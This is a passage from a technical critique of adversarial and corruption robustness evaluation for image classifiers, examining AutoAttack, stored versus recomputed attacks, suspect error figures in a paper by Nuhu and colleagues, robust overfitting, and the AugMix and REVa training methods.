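2. The same attack with a loss that compares the leading scores and doesn't change when someone multiplies them all by a constant.
3. An attack that aims at particular wrong labels and looks for the smallest change that produces them.
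4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only observes how the network's output responds to trial changes.

AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and colleagues found that almost every published model they tested had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than its developers had reported.

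AutoAttack can miss errors too. For one network it gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut this to 7.40%. Square Attack had already done much better than the gradient attacks, although it had less information about the network. This was a warning sign because it should rarely happen unless something is wrong with the gradients.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on *adaptive* attacks, which the tester designs around the defence being tested. They write that running existing attacks with default settings "is not sufficient", even with the best attacks available. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies this advice to thirteen published defences, with a separate attack developed for each. Default settings are less of a problem for the standard networks of Nuhu and colleagues, which have no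 defence to work around. Ten steps of PGD should succeed on most of their images.

### Stored and recomputed attacks

A tester can save one set of attacked images and use it on every network, as researchers do with the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, or run the attack afresh on each network. The two approaches are equivalent for fog but can give opposite results for attacks, as the two-pixel example shows.

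The attack on the first classifier lowered $x_1$ and raised $x_2$ by 0.031 each. Suppose the tester saves the perturbed picture and tries it on a second classifier with weights (1, 1) and the same margin of 0.05. The two changes cancel, so the score remains 0.05 and the second classifier passes. But it is no safer than the first, because an attack computed for it would lower both values, reduce the score by 0.063 and flip the label.

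Testing with weak attacks can greatly understate a real network's error. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to withstand attacks. It labelled 46% of images correctly under a direct attack, but more than 64% when the attacker had no direct access to the network and had to use weaker methods, such as images computed on another model. A tester who used only such images would have put the error at under 36% instead of 54%.

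Stored adversarial images are especially misleading after retraining. Retraining changes the weights and hence the gradients, so images computed on the old network no longer show the new network's worst case. If the error on stored images falls from 60% to 10%, the network has learned to resist the old perturbations, but it may not resist new ones.

An error on a stored adversarial image is a real error if the perturbation is within the budget. Stored images can also reveal failures that a direct attack misses because of gradient masking. RobustBench lists one network whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28% but fell to 64.20% when testers added images computed on the model it was built from. A careful tester would attack the current network directly, test it on any stored images as well, and count an original image as a failure if the network misclassifies either perturbed version.

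Recomputing doesn't require much processing. With the default settings, FGSM needs one gradient per image and the four other attacks that work image by image need ten each, which makes 41 gradients per image, or 410,000 for 10,000 images. A gradient takes roughly as much processing as three ordinary runs of the network, so the total is equivalent to about 1.2 million runs, half of what ranking the training images takes.

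### The published errors

Nuhu and colleagues report adversarial errors for attacked *test* images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the three standard networks and two other versions of the WideResNet. The AugMix version was trained on blends of images altered in simple ways, with no attacked images. The retrained version was made with their own method, which includes images attacked with PGD.

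| Attack | AllConvNet | DenseNet | WideResNet | WideResNet, AugMix | WideResNet, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| R+FGSM | 33.8% | 36.8% | 38.5% | 13.4% | 8.1% |
| BIM | 43.6% | 51.4% | 52.3% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| FGSM | 48.2% | 47.4% | 45.7% | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Momentum FGSM | 51.4% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 22.3% | 11.3% |
| PGD | 55.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% | 14.7% | 8.1% |
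| Universal perturbation | 86.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 35.9% | 15.4% |

Nuhu and colleagues summarise each network by the average success rate of the six attacks against it, which is 53.1% for the AllConvNet. An average is a poor measure of the worst case, because adding a seventh attack that did nothing would lower it to about 46% without making the network any less vulnerable. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. The share of images on which at least one attack succeeds would be a better summary. Nuhu and colleagues don't report it, but it can't be lower than the highest success rate of any single attack, so it is at least 86.2% for the AllConvNet.

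### Where the numbers conflict

The universal perturbation causes the most errors in every column. This would be impossible with equal budgets and the best per-image attack, because that attack would find an error-causing change for every image the network misclassifies under the universal perturbation. On 10,000 test images, the AllConvNet makes 8,615 errors under the universal perturbation and 5,527 under PGD. Either PGD missed at least 3,088 vulnerable images, or the universal perturbation had a larger budget. The default settings don't show which is true, because torchattacks doesn't list a universal perturbation among its attacks.

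The error rates under PGD and BIM also differ more than expected. With the current defaults, the two attacks differ only in the random starting point, which hardly affected the final loss in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Yet the error rate under PGD is 11.6 percentage points higher than under BIM on the AllConvNet, and 16 points higher on the CIFAR-100 version of the network. Default settings can change between library versions, and Nuhu and colleagues don't give the version they used. A smaller budget for BIM would be one explanation.

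In their introduction, Nuhu and colleagues put the AllConvNet's error under BIM at about 80%, but their table lists it as 43.6%. Both figures appear in the September 2025 version, which they had not revised as of January 2026. The higher figure is closer to what one would expect of an undefended network.

All the PGD errors for the standard networks look low. The standard WideResNet misclassifies 56.1% of images, whereas the one on RobustBench misclassifies all of them. The two networks differ in size, and AutoAttack is stronger than ten steps of PGD, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap of 44 percentage points on a network without any defence.

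### An error of 8% under attack

The retrained WideResNet misclassifies 8.1% of the test images under PGD, 2.9 points more than on clean images. If this were its robust error at 8/255, it would be by far the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier known. As of 2 April 2026, the best network on RobustBench had a robust error of 26.29% (a robust accuracy of 73.71%). That network was a 94-layer WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, whereas Nuhu and colleagues used 50,000 photographs and a 40-layer WideResNet with layers an eighth as wide.

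The same is true on CIFAR-100. Their three retrained networks misclassify 27.7% to 28.9% of images under PGD, while the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, an error of 57.34%.

Some of the gap must come from the use of different attacks, since AutoAttack finds errors that PGD misses. But for networks trained on attacked images in the usual way, the two attacks tend to give similar accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under their own attack in 2017, and the leaderboard lists a network from their paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack. A correction of two points, or even ten, would still leave the retrained WideResNet well above the record.

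The AugMix results are the strongest reason to doubt the PGD test. The AugMix WideResNet was trained without adversarial images, yet its error under PGD is 14.7%, little more than half the record robust error. Nuhu and colleagues write in their introduction that AugMix generalises poorly to adversarial images. If a network can beat the record without adversarial training, the test is almost certainly too easy.

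If Nuhu and colleagues computed the attacked images once, on some other network, and stored them, that would explain most of this. Every network in the table would have faced attacks designed for a different one. The standard networks would do badly but not terribly, and those with more robust training would do much better. The FGSM results fit this explanation. FGSM does more damage than PGD to both the AugMix and the retrained WideResNet, although PGD's ten optimized steps should do more damage than FGSM's single step. On a network for which neither attack was computed, the exact direction of the change matters less and its size matters more, and FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget.

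The pattern is slightly different on ImageNet-100, where the standard ResNet-18 has an average error of 93.4% over the six attacks, about what a direct attack should produce. The average error is 48.0% for the AugMix version and 36.1% for the retrained one. This would make sense if the images were made by attacking the standard ResNet-18 and then reused to test the other two versions.

All this is inference, because Nuhu and colleagues don't state which network they used to compute the attacked sets. Incorrect settings could also have contributed to the low errors. For example, torchattacks is designed for pixel values between 0 and 1. If a script has rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows only half the intended perturbation.

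These results give only lower bounds on the robust error of the retrained WideResNet at 8/255. The error is at least 8.1% if PGD kept to its budget, and at least 15.4% if the universal perturbation also kept to its budget. The true figure could be far higher. The retraining may still help. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* makes the same point about the thirteen defences it examines, that a flawed evaluation leaves open whether the technique helps. Only a strong attack on the retrained network can settle that question here.

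### A more informative adversarial score

Since six attacks with one budget mostly repeat the same test, a developer would learn more from one good attack at several budgets. Let $d_{in}(x_i)$ again be the input margin of image $i$ (zero if the network errs on the clean image). The robust error at budget $b$ is then

$$R(b) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_{in}(x_i) \le b}{\text{number of images}}.$$

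The adversarial error equals the clean error at a perturbation budget of zero and cannot fall as the budget grows. Two networks that both fail on every image at a budget of 8/255 may have very different errors at 1/255, and reporting only the error at 8/255 would hide that difference.

The curve also helps expose a broken attack. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn every picture plain grey, so the error must eventually approach that of guessing or worse. If the measured curve levels off at 20%, the attack has failed. Carlini and colleagues include such a curve in their checklist for evaluations. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist point by point for its own defence. It also mentions checking that more attack steps no longer raise the error, and testing with attacks not used in training. Testing with unseen attacks is relevant to the retrained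 networks of Nuhu and colleagues, since they trained on PGD images and four of the other five attacks are close relatives of PGD.

The developer can get a profile covering different types of perturbation by varying what the attacker may do. RobustBench has separate CIFAR-10 rankings for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value and for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. The first limit allows a faint change everywhere, while the second also allows a stronger change concentrated on a few pixels. A network that does well under one limit and badly under the other has a specific weakness. The corruption half of the test provides the same kind of information.

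## How memorization and robust overfitting can hide failures

A correct answer on a corrupted training image is weak evidence of robustness, because a network that has memorized the image may also answer correctly. Memorization is hardest to distinguish from robustness when the network has trained on the altered copies themselves, and the best-studied case is adversarial training.

### Training on attacked images

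Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version of it. Formally, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, for example up to 8/255 per pixel value. The inner maximum is the worst change to image $x_i$ that the budget allows. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from these worst cases. Developers approximate the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD and recompute it against the current weights each time the image comes up. After 200 passes through the data, the network has seen about 200 attacked versions of every picture.

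Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network in this way on CIFAR-10. It correctly labelled about 97% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, which the paper misprints as the error rate. Testing the network only on attacked training images would have hidden how often it fails on new ones.

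The same method produced little gap between training and test images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where its robust accuracy was about 90%.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks often reach zero training error, and their test error usually keeps falling or stays flat as training continues, so the common practice is to train for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this practice does harm in adversarial training. After a certain point, the robust error on training images continues to fall while the robust error on test images rises. They call this *robust overfitting*.

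They trained networks on four datasets, measured the robust test error throughout, and compared the lowest value with the average over the last five passes. On CIFAR-10 they used a Wide ResNet and 200 passes, with a tenfold cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) after 100 passes and another after 150. The attack was ten steps of PGD, both in training and in testing. For ImageNet they took robust networks that other researchers had released and trained them further. These are the results for limits on the change to each pixel value:

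| Dataset and budget | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, same best point | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The ImageNet increase is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. The error varied a lot from pass to pass (the standard deviation over the last five is 8.9 points), and the network also got much worse on clean images, so part of the rise reflects a general decline. The other three rows show a loss of robustness alone much more clearly, because clean test error fell slightly while robust test error rose by 7 to 8 points.

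The effect also appeared when Rice and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, though it was smaller on CIFAR-10 (robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%) and barely visible on SVHN (25.2% to 26.4%). It also appeared with FGSM in place of PGD, and with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust error was usually lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves, but the error still rose eventually, and its lowest point was higher.

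### Both visible errors improve while robustness declines

Rice and colleagues published robust training errors only as curves, but their code repository, *robust overfitting*, includes logs with exact values. One log is from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a learning rate that dropped after 60 epochs. This network is smaller than the one in the table above, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.

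| Passes completed | Robust training error | Robust test error | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54.0% | 52.8% | 26.6% |
| 61 | 47.7% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| 65 (best) | 43.7% | 47.4% | 18.9% |
| 85 | 39.3% | 49.3% | 17.9% |
| 110 | 36.1% | 51.9% | 16.7% |

From pass 65 to pass 110, robust training error fell by 7.6 points and robust test error rose by 4.5, so the gap between them widened from under 4 points to almost 16. The true gap is probably a little larger, because the logged training error is an average over each pass, during which the network was still improving.

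A developer who monitored attacked training images and clean test images would have seen steady improvement on both. Only the error on attacked new images got worse. The same pattern appeared when Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths. At every width, the version with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust training error than the final version. A developer who chose between these two versions by robust training error would therefore have picked the less robust one every time.

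Rice and colleagues write that robust overfitting "cannot be detected on the training set". They contrast it with *catastrophic overfitting*, which can be detected there. Catastrophic overfitting happens when a developer trains with a single-step attack such as FGSM and the network learns to resist only that attack. Running PGD on a batch of training images exposes the failure immediately, because the network has trained on the images but not on PGD. This is encouraging for tests on training data, as long as the tester uses a perturbation that the network hasn't trained on.

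### A thousand held-out images

Detecting robust overfitting takes few new images. Rice and colleagues removed 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. During training, they regularly tested the network on attacked copies of the 1,000 images, and they kept the version with the lowest error. That version's robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version they would have chosen using the test set.

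Testing on 1,000 images was enough to choose a good version, even though an error rate measured on that many images is uncertain by about three points either way. Every version was tested on the same images, so differences between versions are more reliable than any single error rate. It was also enough to avoid the long stretch in which robustness declines, without finding the exact best version.

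This weakens the argument that developers should test on training data to avoid setting aside a holdout set, since the holdout set here took only 2% of the data. The argument would be stronger for a dataset of 300 X-rays, where 2% is six images, too few for a reliable test.

Stopping early was also hard to improve on as a remedy. Penalising large weights, masking patches of the images and blending pairs of images each left the final network with a robust test error of at least 48.8%. Larger networks had lower error both at their best point in training and at the end (41.8% and 48.8% for the widest one), but their error still rose between those two points.

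### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues offer a reason why a network can fit attacked training images so well and learn so little from them. They study a very simple source of data. There are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an "image" is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The two classes have average images $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, and each example is its class average plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. With $d$ pixels, $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1, and $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

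One training example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The classifier is simply $w = yx$, and it labels a new example by the sign of its inner product with $w$. For a small robust error at budget $\varepsilon$, averaging $n$ examples in the same way suffices if

$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

apart from very small budgets, for which one example is still enough. No learning algorithm of any kind can do much better. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, the expected robust error is practically 50%, as bad as always giving the same answer.

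Suppose, for example, that $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 5$. With a single training example, a new example of the right class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ can shift every pixel by 0.25 against the sign of the matching entry of $w$, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. Those entries are mostly noise and average about 4 in absolute value, so the score drops by about 10,200, and roughly half of the new examples get the wrong label.

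The same attack on the *training* example fails. The example's score is its inner product with itself, about 260,000, because the noise in $w$ is the example's own noise. The attack lowers that score by only 10,200, which is too little to change the prediction. So this classifier is perfectly robust on its training data, even without training on attacked examples, but no better than chance on new data.

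Averaging four examples halves the noise in $w$. The attack now removes about 5,400 points out of 10,000 and changes the label of fewer than one new example in 1,000. The clean classifier needed one example because random noise mostly cancels in the inner product, whereas an attacker can make all the noise shift the inner product in the same direction. The number of examples needed to suppress this noise grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

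How much extra data robustness requires can depend heavily on how the data are distributed, and real images don't form two round clouds of points. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second model, in which every pixel is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack that changes each pixel by less than 1, and it needs no extra data. Rounding doesn't work this way for CIFAR photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values, but MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, which may be why robust training works so well on them.

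Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the expected robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part depends only on whether the network's answer changes under perturbation, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled images. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that more data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and standard models. This gap is in the error on clean images, so the result doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues.

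With too little data, adversarial training can increase robust error, the error on attacked examples. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows this on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attacker could cover a 2-by-2 patch of each picture. The paper's theory covers a linear classifier on data in which only the first number in each input depends on the class and the rest is noise. The attack moves that first number towards the other class, so a classifier trained on attacked examples relies less on it and more on noise that happens to separate the training examples. If there are fewer examples than noise dimensions, the classifier still gets every attacked training example right, but its robust error on new data rises with the attack strength used in training. The result concerns attacks that remove information about the object, such as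 masks or motion blur on a moving animal. Even against masks, adversarial training helped when there was enough data.

### What recent work blames

Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two factors from earlier experiments, sharp minima of the loss and memorization of examples on which the network isn't robust. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes robust overfitting to memorization, and extends the explanation to ordinary and catastrophic overfitting. In all three kinds of overfitting, the network suddenly becomes very confident about certain training patterns, and its performance on new images suffers. In the 2025 paper's experiments, a training method that hinders this behavior reduced all three, which is better evidence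 than a correlation would be.

Other papers explain robust overfitting differently. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes it mainly to neglected statistical error. A training set is only a sample, so the worst case over it differs from the worst case over the distribution it was drawn from. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examines the features that the network uses for different classes. On CIFAR-10, it also finds severe robust overfitting at larger perturbation budgets but much less at 2/255. These explanations may well be compatible. A larger budget makes it harder to fit the training images with features that also work on new images, which leaves more for the network to memorise.

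If memorization is the main cause, a test on weak samples would lose the images most likely to reveal the weakness. The images a network memorizes late in training were probably fragile earlier. Once the network has memorized them, it also labels their neighbours correctly, so the ranking no longer picks them.

More data helps, but the evidence that it removes robust overfitting is mixed. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures from the web, labelled by a standard classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training set. The severe rise in robust test error disappeared, and the best version had an error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the extra pictures. But the error still varied by almost ten percentage points from pass to pass, even after the training error had settled, and averaged 47.1% at the end. A developer would still have needed held-out images to find a good version. The RobustBench leader,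 trained with 300 million synthetic images, has a far lower robust error, but the leaderboard lists only test errors, so it doesn't show how much overfitting remains. The latest of these papers, from May 2026, still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training and the remedies for it as partial.

### Training on distorted images

A network trained on common corruptions can also overfit to the type of corruption. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs and compared them with people. The networks consistently did better than people on the distortion used in training, but did very badly on other distortions. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, although the two look much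 alike to a person.

Memorised pictures can't explain this, since the networks did well on new photographs with the familiar distortion. They had learned to handle one kind of noise. A developer who trains and tests on salt-and-pepper noise will miss the weakness to uniform noise, even with held-out images. A good score can fail to carry over because the network memorised its training images or because it learned to handle only one kind of noise, and holding out images guards against only the first problem.

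### An experiment with four groups of images

Nobody has measured how much testing on training images hides failures in the standard networks of Nuhu and colleagues. One model and one corruption, such as glass blur, would be enough to measure this. The tester would blur four groups of CIFAR-10 images: a random 10,000 training images, the weakest 10,000 training images, all 10,000 test images, and the weakest 2,000 test images, ranked by the same procedure as the training images. The invented errors below show how to read the result.

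| Random training | Random held-out | Weak training | Weak held-out | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% | Training on a picture gives no protection against blur. The higher error on weak samples comes from selection alone. |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 45% | Familiarity hides most failures. Errors on training images are far below those on new images. |
| 24% | 30% | 25% | 45% | The network has mainly memorised its fragile images, so the weak samples miss the failures they are meant to find. |
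| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | Instability under random noise is unrelated to blur, and ranking the images is wasted effort. |

The second pattern would be less of a problem if it held equally for every corruption, because the corruption types would still be ranked correctly. If familiarity with an image helped the classifier handle blur but not frost, the ranking would also be wrong. Xu and Mannor's bound is far too loose to rule out any of these patterns, so the tester has to run the experiment and repeat it for a few more corruptions.

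Errors on unblurred images complicate the comparison between training and held-out images. Dropping the images that the network gets wrong before any blur is not quite fair, because it removes the hardest held-out images but keeps equally hard training images that the network has memorised. A better design trains two networks, leaving a different 5,000 images out of each one's training set. Each of those 10,000 images has then been used to train only one of the networks, so the tester can compare errors on the same images. This requires training a second network.

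Running the experiment on both a standard network and one trained with glass blur would show how much training on the corruption changes the pattern. Work on adversarial training suggests that the blur-trained network would do much better on training images than on new ones, but this is a guess for blur.

Until someone does this, how useful the training-set test is depends on what the network was trained on. A network that was never trained on glass blur can't have fit the blurred copies, so its errors on them are informative. A low error rate would be less informative, as the single-example classifier shows. Once a developer has trained the network on blurred copies of these images, a low error rate on them mostly confirms that the training worked, and the developer needs new images to test whether the network can handle blur.

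## Retraining on the failed types, and whether the gains carry over

Once a developer knows which perturbation types a network fails on, the obvious fix is to train it on those types. Nuhu and colleagues do this by extending AugMix, a training method whose designers deliberately kept the benchmark's corruptions out of training.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, train on a wide variety of mild alterations, in the hope that the network will also cope with corruptions it has never seen. They alter an image $x$ as follows:

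1. Make three copies, and put each through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Blend the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend the outcome with the original image, using a random number $m$ between 0 and 1.

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

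Long chains of operations give more variety but can make a picture unrecognisable. Blending several short chains also gives variety, while keeping the result close to the original.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with corruptions in ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness and all noise and blur. The separation isn't perfect, because an operation they kept, reducing the colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*.

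AugMix also adds a term to the loss that penalises the network for changing its answer. For each image, the network produces a list of confidences for the original, $p_{\text{orig}}$, and for two altered copies, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $M$ for the average of the three lists, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big), \qquad \text{KL}[p\|M] = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

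The divergence is zero if the three lists are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose instead that there is one altered copy and two classes, and the network gives "frog" a confidence of 0.9 on the original and 0.5 on the copy. The divergence is then 0.10. If the network were certain of "frog" on the original and certain of "truck" on the copy, the divergence would be 0.69, the largest value possible for two lists.

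This term does not use the true label. It would not penalize a network that classified every image, altered or not, as a frog, so AugMix also keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image.

Most of the benefit comes from varying the training pictures. A WideResNet with standard training had an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Training with random chains of image edits, without blending, cut this to 17.0%. Adding blending cut it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%.

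### Adding the worst corruptions and an attack

Nuhu and colleagues call their extension Robustness Enhancement via Validation, or REVa. The idea of choosing training alterations to suit a known weakness comes from earlier work, including *Out-of-domain robustness via targeted augmentations* by Gao and colleagues (2023). Nuhu and colleagues say this approach brought significant gains, but only against corruptions, so they combine it with adversarial examples.

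They add the worst corruption from each of the four groups, as measured on the weak training images, to AugMix's list of operations. For the AllConvNet, these are frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise. They write that each type should have the severity at which the network starts to do badly, but their experiments use severity 3 for all of them. They also attack each training image with 40 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet-100.

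The network then trains on a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \beta\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_{\text{augmix}}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{adv}}, y).$$

Here $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the list of confidences for the attacked copy. Nuhu and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = (1-\alpha)\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight that AugMix gives its consistency term, so the loss on attacked images counts half as much as the loss on clean ones, and the consistency term has half its usual weight. The network learns to predict the true label for the clean and attacked copies, but for the corrupted copy it learns only to match its prediction for the clean one.

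The formula compares the original with one altered copy instead of two. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this version and found it worked less well.

If Nuhu and colleagues kept AugMix's random blending, the network trained on added corruptions much weaker than severity 3. Each chain has an average weight of 1/3, and the original image makes up half of the final blend on average, so blending reduces Gaussian noise in one chain to about a sixth of its strength. On CIFAR, this lowers the standard deviation of severity 3 noise from 0.08 to about 0.013 on average. The mildest noise in the test has a standard deviation of 0.04, and only about 6% of the copies with noise in one chain would have noise at least that strong.

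### Errors on held-out images

The table gives the average error on corrupted test images across the fifteen types. REVa⁻ omits the four added corruptions, keeping the attacked images and using only AugMix's default operations. The last column gives the p-value that Nuhu and colleagues report for the difference between REVa and AugMix.

| Network and test set | Standard | AugMix | REVa⁻ | REVa | p-value |
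|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet, CIFAR-10-C | 31.6% | 15.6% | chart only | 10.9% | 0.00 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10-C | 29.1% | 11.6% | 15.6% | 9.0% | 0.04 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 27.5% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 0.03 |
| AllConvNet, CIFAR-100-C | 56.7% | 42.7% | chart only | 34.8% | 0.01 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100-C | 55.5% | 36.9% | 37.5% | 33.0% | 0.30 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 52.5% | 35.3% | 35.9% | 32.6% | 0.27 |
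| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100-C | 57.0% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 39.4% | 0.08 |
| Swin V2 B, ImageNet-100-C | 30.1% | 27.5% | 28.7% | 23.7% | 0.14 |

REVa has the lowest error in every row, and on CIFAR-10-C its error is about a third of the standard networks'. But AugMix alone accounts for most of that improvement. For the WideResNet, AugMix lowers the error by 16.2 points, and REVa lowers it by another 2.2.

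One number in the table is almost certainly a mistake. Nuhu and colleagues print 15.603 for three different quantities: the corruption error of the AugMix AllConvNet, the corruption error of the REVa⁻ DenseNet, and the same DenseNet's mean error under attack. The first is plausible, because Hendrycks and colleagues measured 15.0% for an AugMix AllConvNet. The DenseNet's corruption error stands out, because every other REVa⁻ error is within about a point of the AugMix error.

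The clean errors have a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, all six clean errors listed for the three standard networks and their AugMix versions match those published by Hendrycks and colleagues to a tenth of a point. Nuhu and colleagues probably took them from that paper instead of measuring their own networks. If they did the same for CIFAR-100, that could explain why multiplying their published ratios by the listed clean errors gives corruption errors above 100%.

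REVa also doesn't seem to raise the error on clean images, which is surprising. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a WideResNet on attacked images, its clean error rose from 5.2% to 17.1%. The REVa WideResNet has a clean error of 5.2%. REVa gives the clean loss twice the weight of the adversarial loss, which should limit the increase but probably wouldn't eliminate it. Another possible reason is that Nuhu and colleagues attacked the training images once and stored the results. They describe the attacked images as a dataset and don't say whether they recomputed them as the weights changed. Fixed copies are much easier for a network to learn than fresh attacks, but it also learns less from them.

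### Four of the fifteen test types were in the training

Hendrycks and Dietterich reserve the fifteen corruption types for testing, but REVa trains on four of them, so its average isn't comparable with AugMix's. A fair comparison would use the error on the other eleven types, which Nuhu and colleagues don't report.

The four types could account for the whole gain. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C, REVa's average is 2.2 points lower than AugMix's, or 33 points in total over fifteen types. A fall of 8.4 points on each of the four would produce that total even if the other eleven had not improved. The AllConvNet would need a fall of 17.7 points on each, which is also possible. Nuhu and colleagues report a ratio of 7.50 for the AugMix AllConvNet under Gaussian noise, or an error of about 49%, so noise alone left a lot of room for improvement.

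Bar charts for the AllConvNet give some evidence that the gains carry over. On CIFAR-10-C, REVa did better than REVa⁻ under all fifteen corruption types. Performance improved under shot noise and impulse noise, although Gaussian noise was the only noise type among the added operations. On CIFAR-100-C, REVa did better under every type except motion blur and defocus blur, where it did worse. Nuhu and colleagues suggest that training on glass blur led the network to concentrate on local distortions at the expense of other kinds of blur. They haven't tested this explanation, but the result shows that training on one kind of blur can harm performance on another.

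Improvement on other noises is weak evidence of general robustness, because those noises resemble the one used in training. For this reason, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) warn in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that removing only Gaussian noise from the test is not enough. Rusak and colleagues also report results without any of the noise types. Removing every group that contains a training corruption would leave nothing to test REVa on, since it trains on one type from each group. A better test would use corruptions unlike any of the four it trains on, such as spatter and saturation from the benchmark's extra types.

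On ImageNet-100, even the choice of corruption types may have depended on the test set. The error profile that Nuhu and colleagues used there most likely came from corrupted test images. If so, REVa trained on the types that caused the most errors on the same images used for the final score.

### Did choosing the worst types help?

Nuhu and colleagues take REVa's gains over REVa⁻ as evidence of the power of their validation procedure. But REVa⁻ adds no test corruptions, so the comparison shows that adding four helps, not that the *worst* four help more than any others would.

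To find out, a developer could train a third version on a random type from each group, and a fourth on the mildest type from each. If the random version did as well as REVa, the developer wouldn't need an error profile to choose the types. A fifth version could train on all fifteen. Someone who wants a reliable product and doesn't care about benchmark rules can train on every corruption likely to occur. Picking the worst types is useful only if training on every type takes too much computation or harms the classifier.

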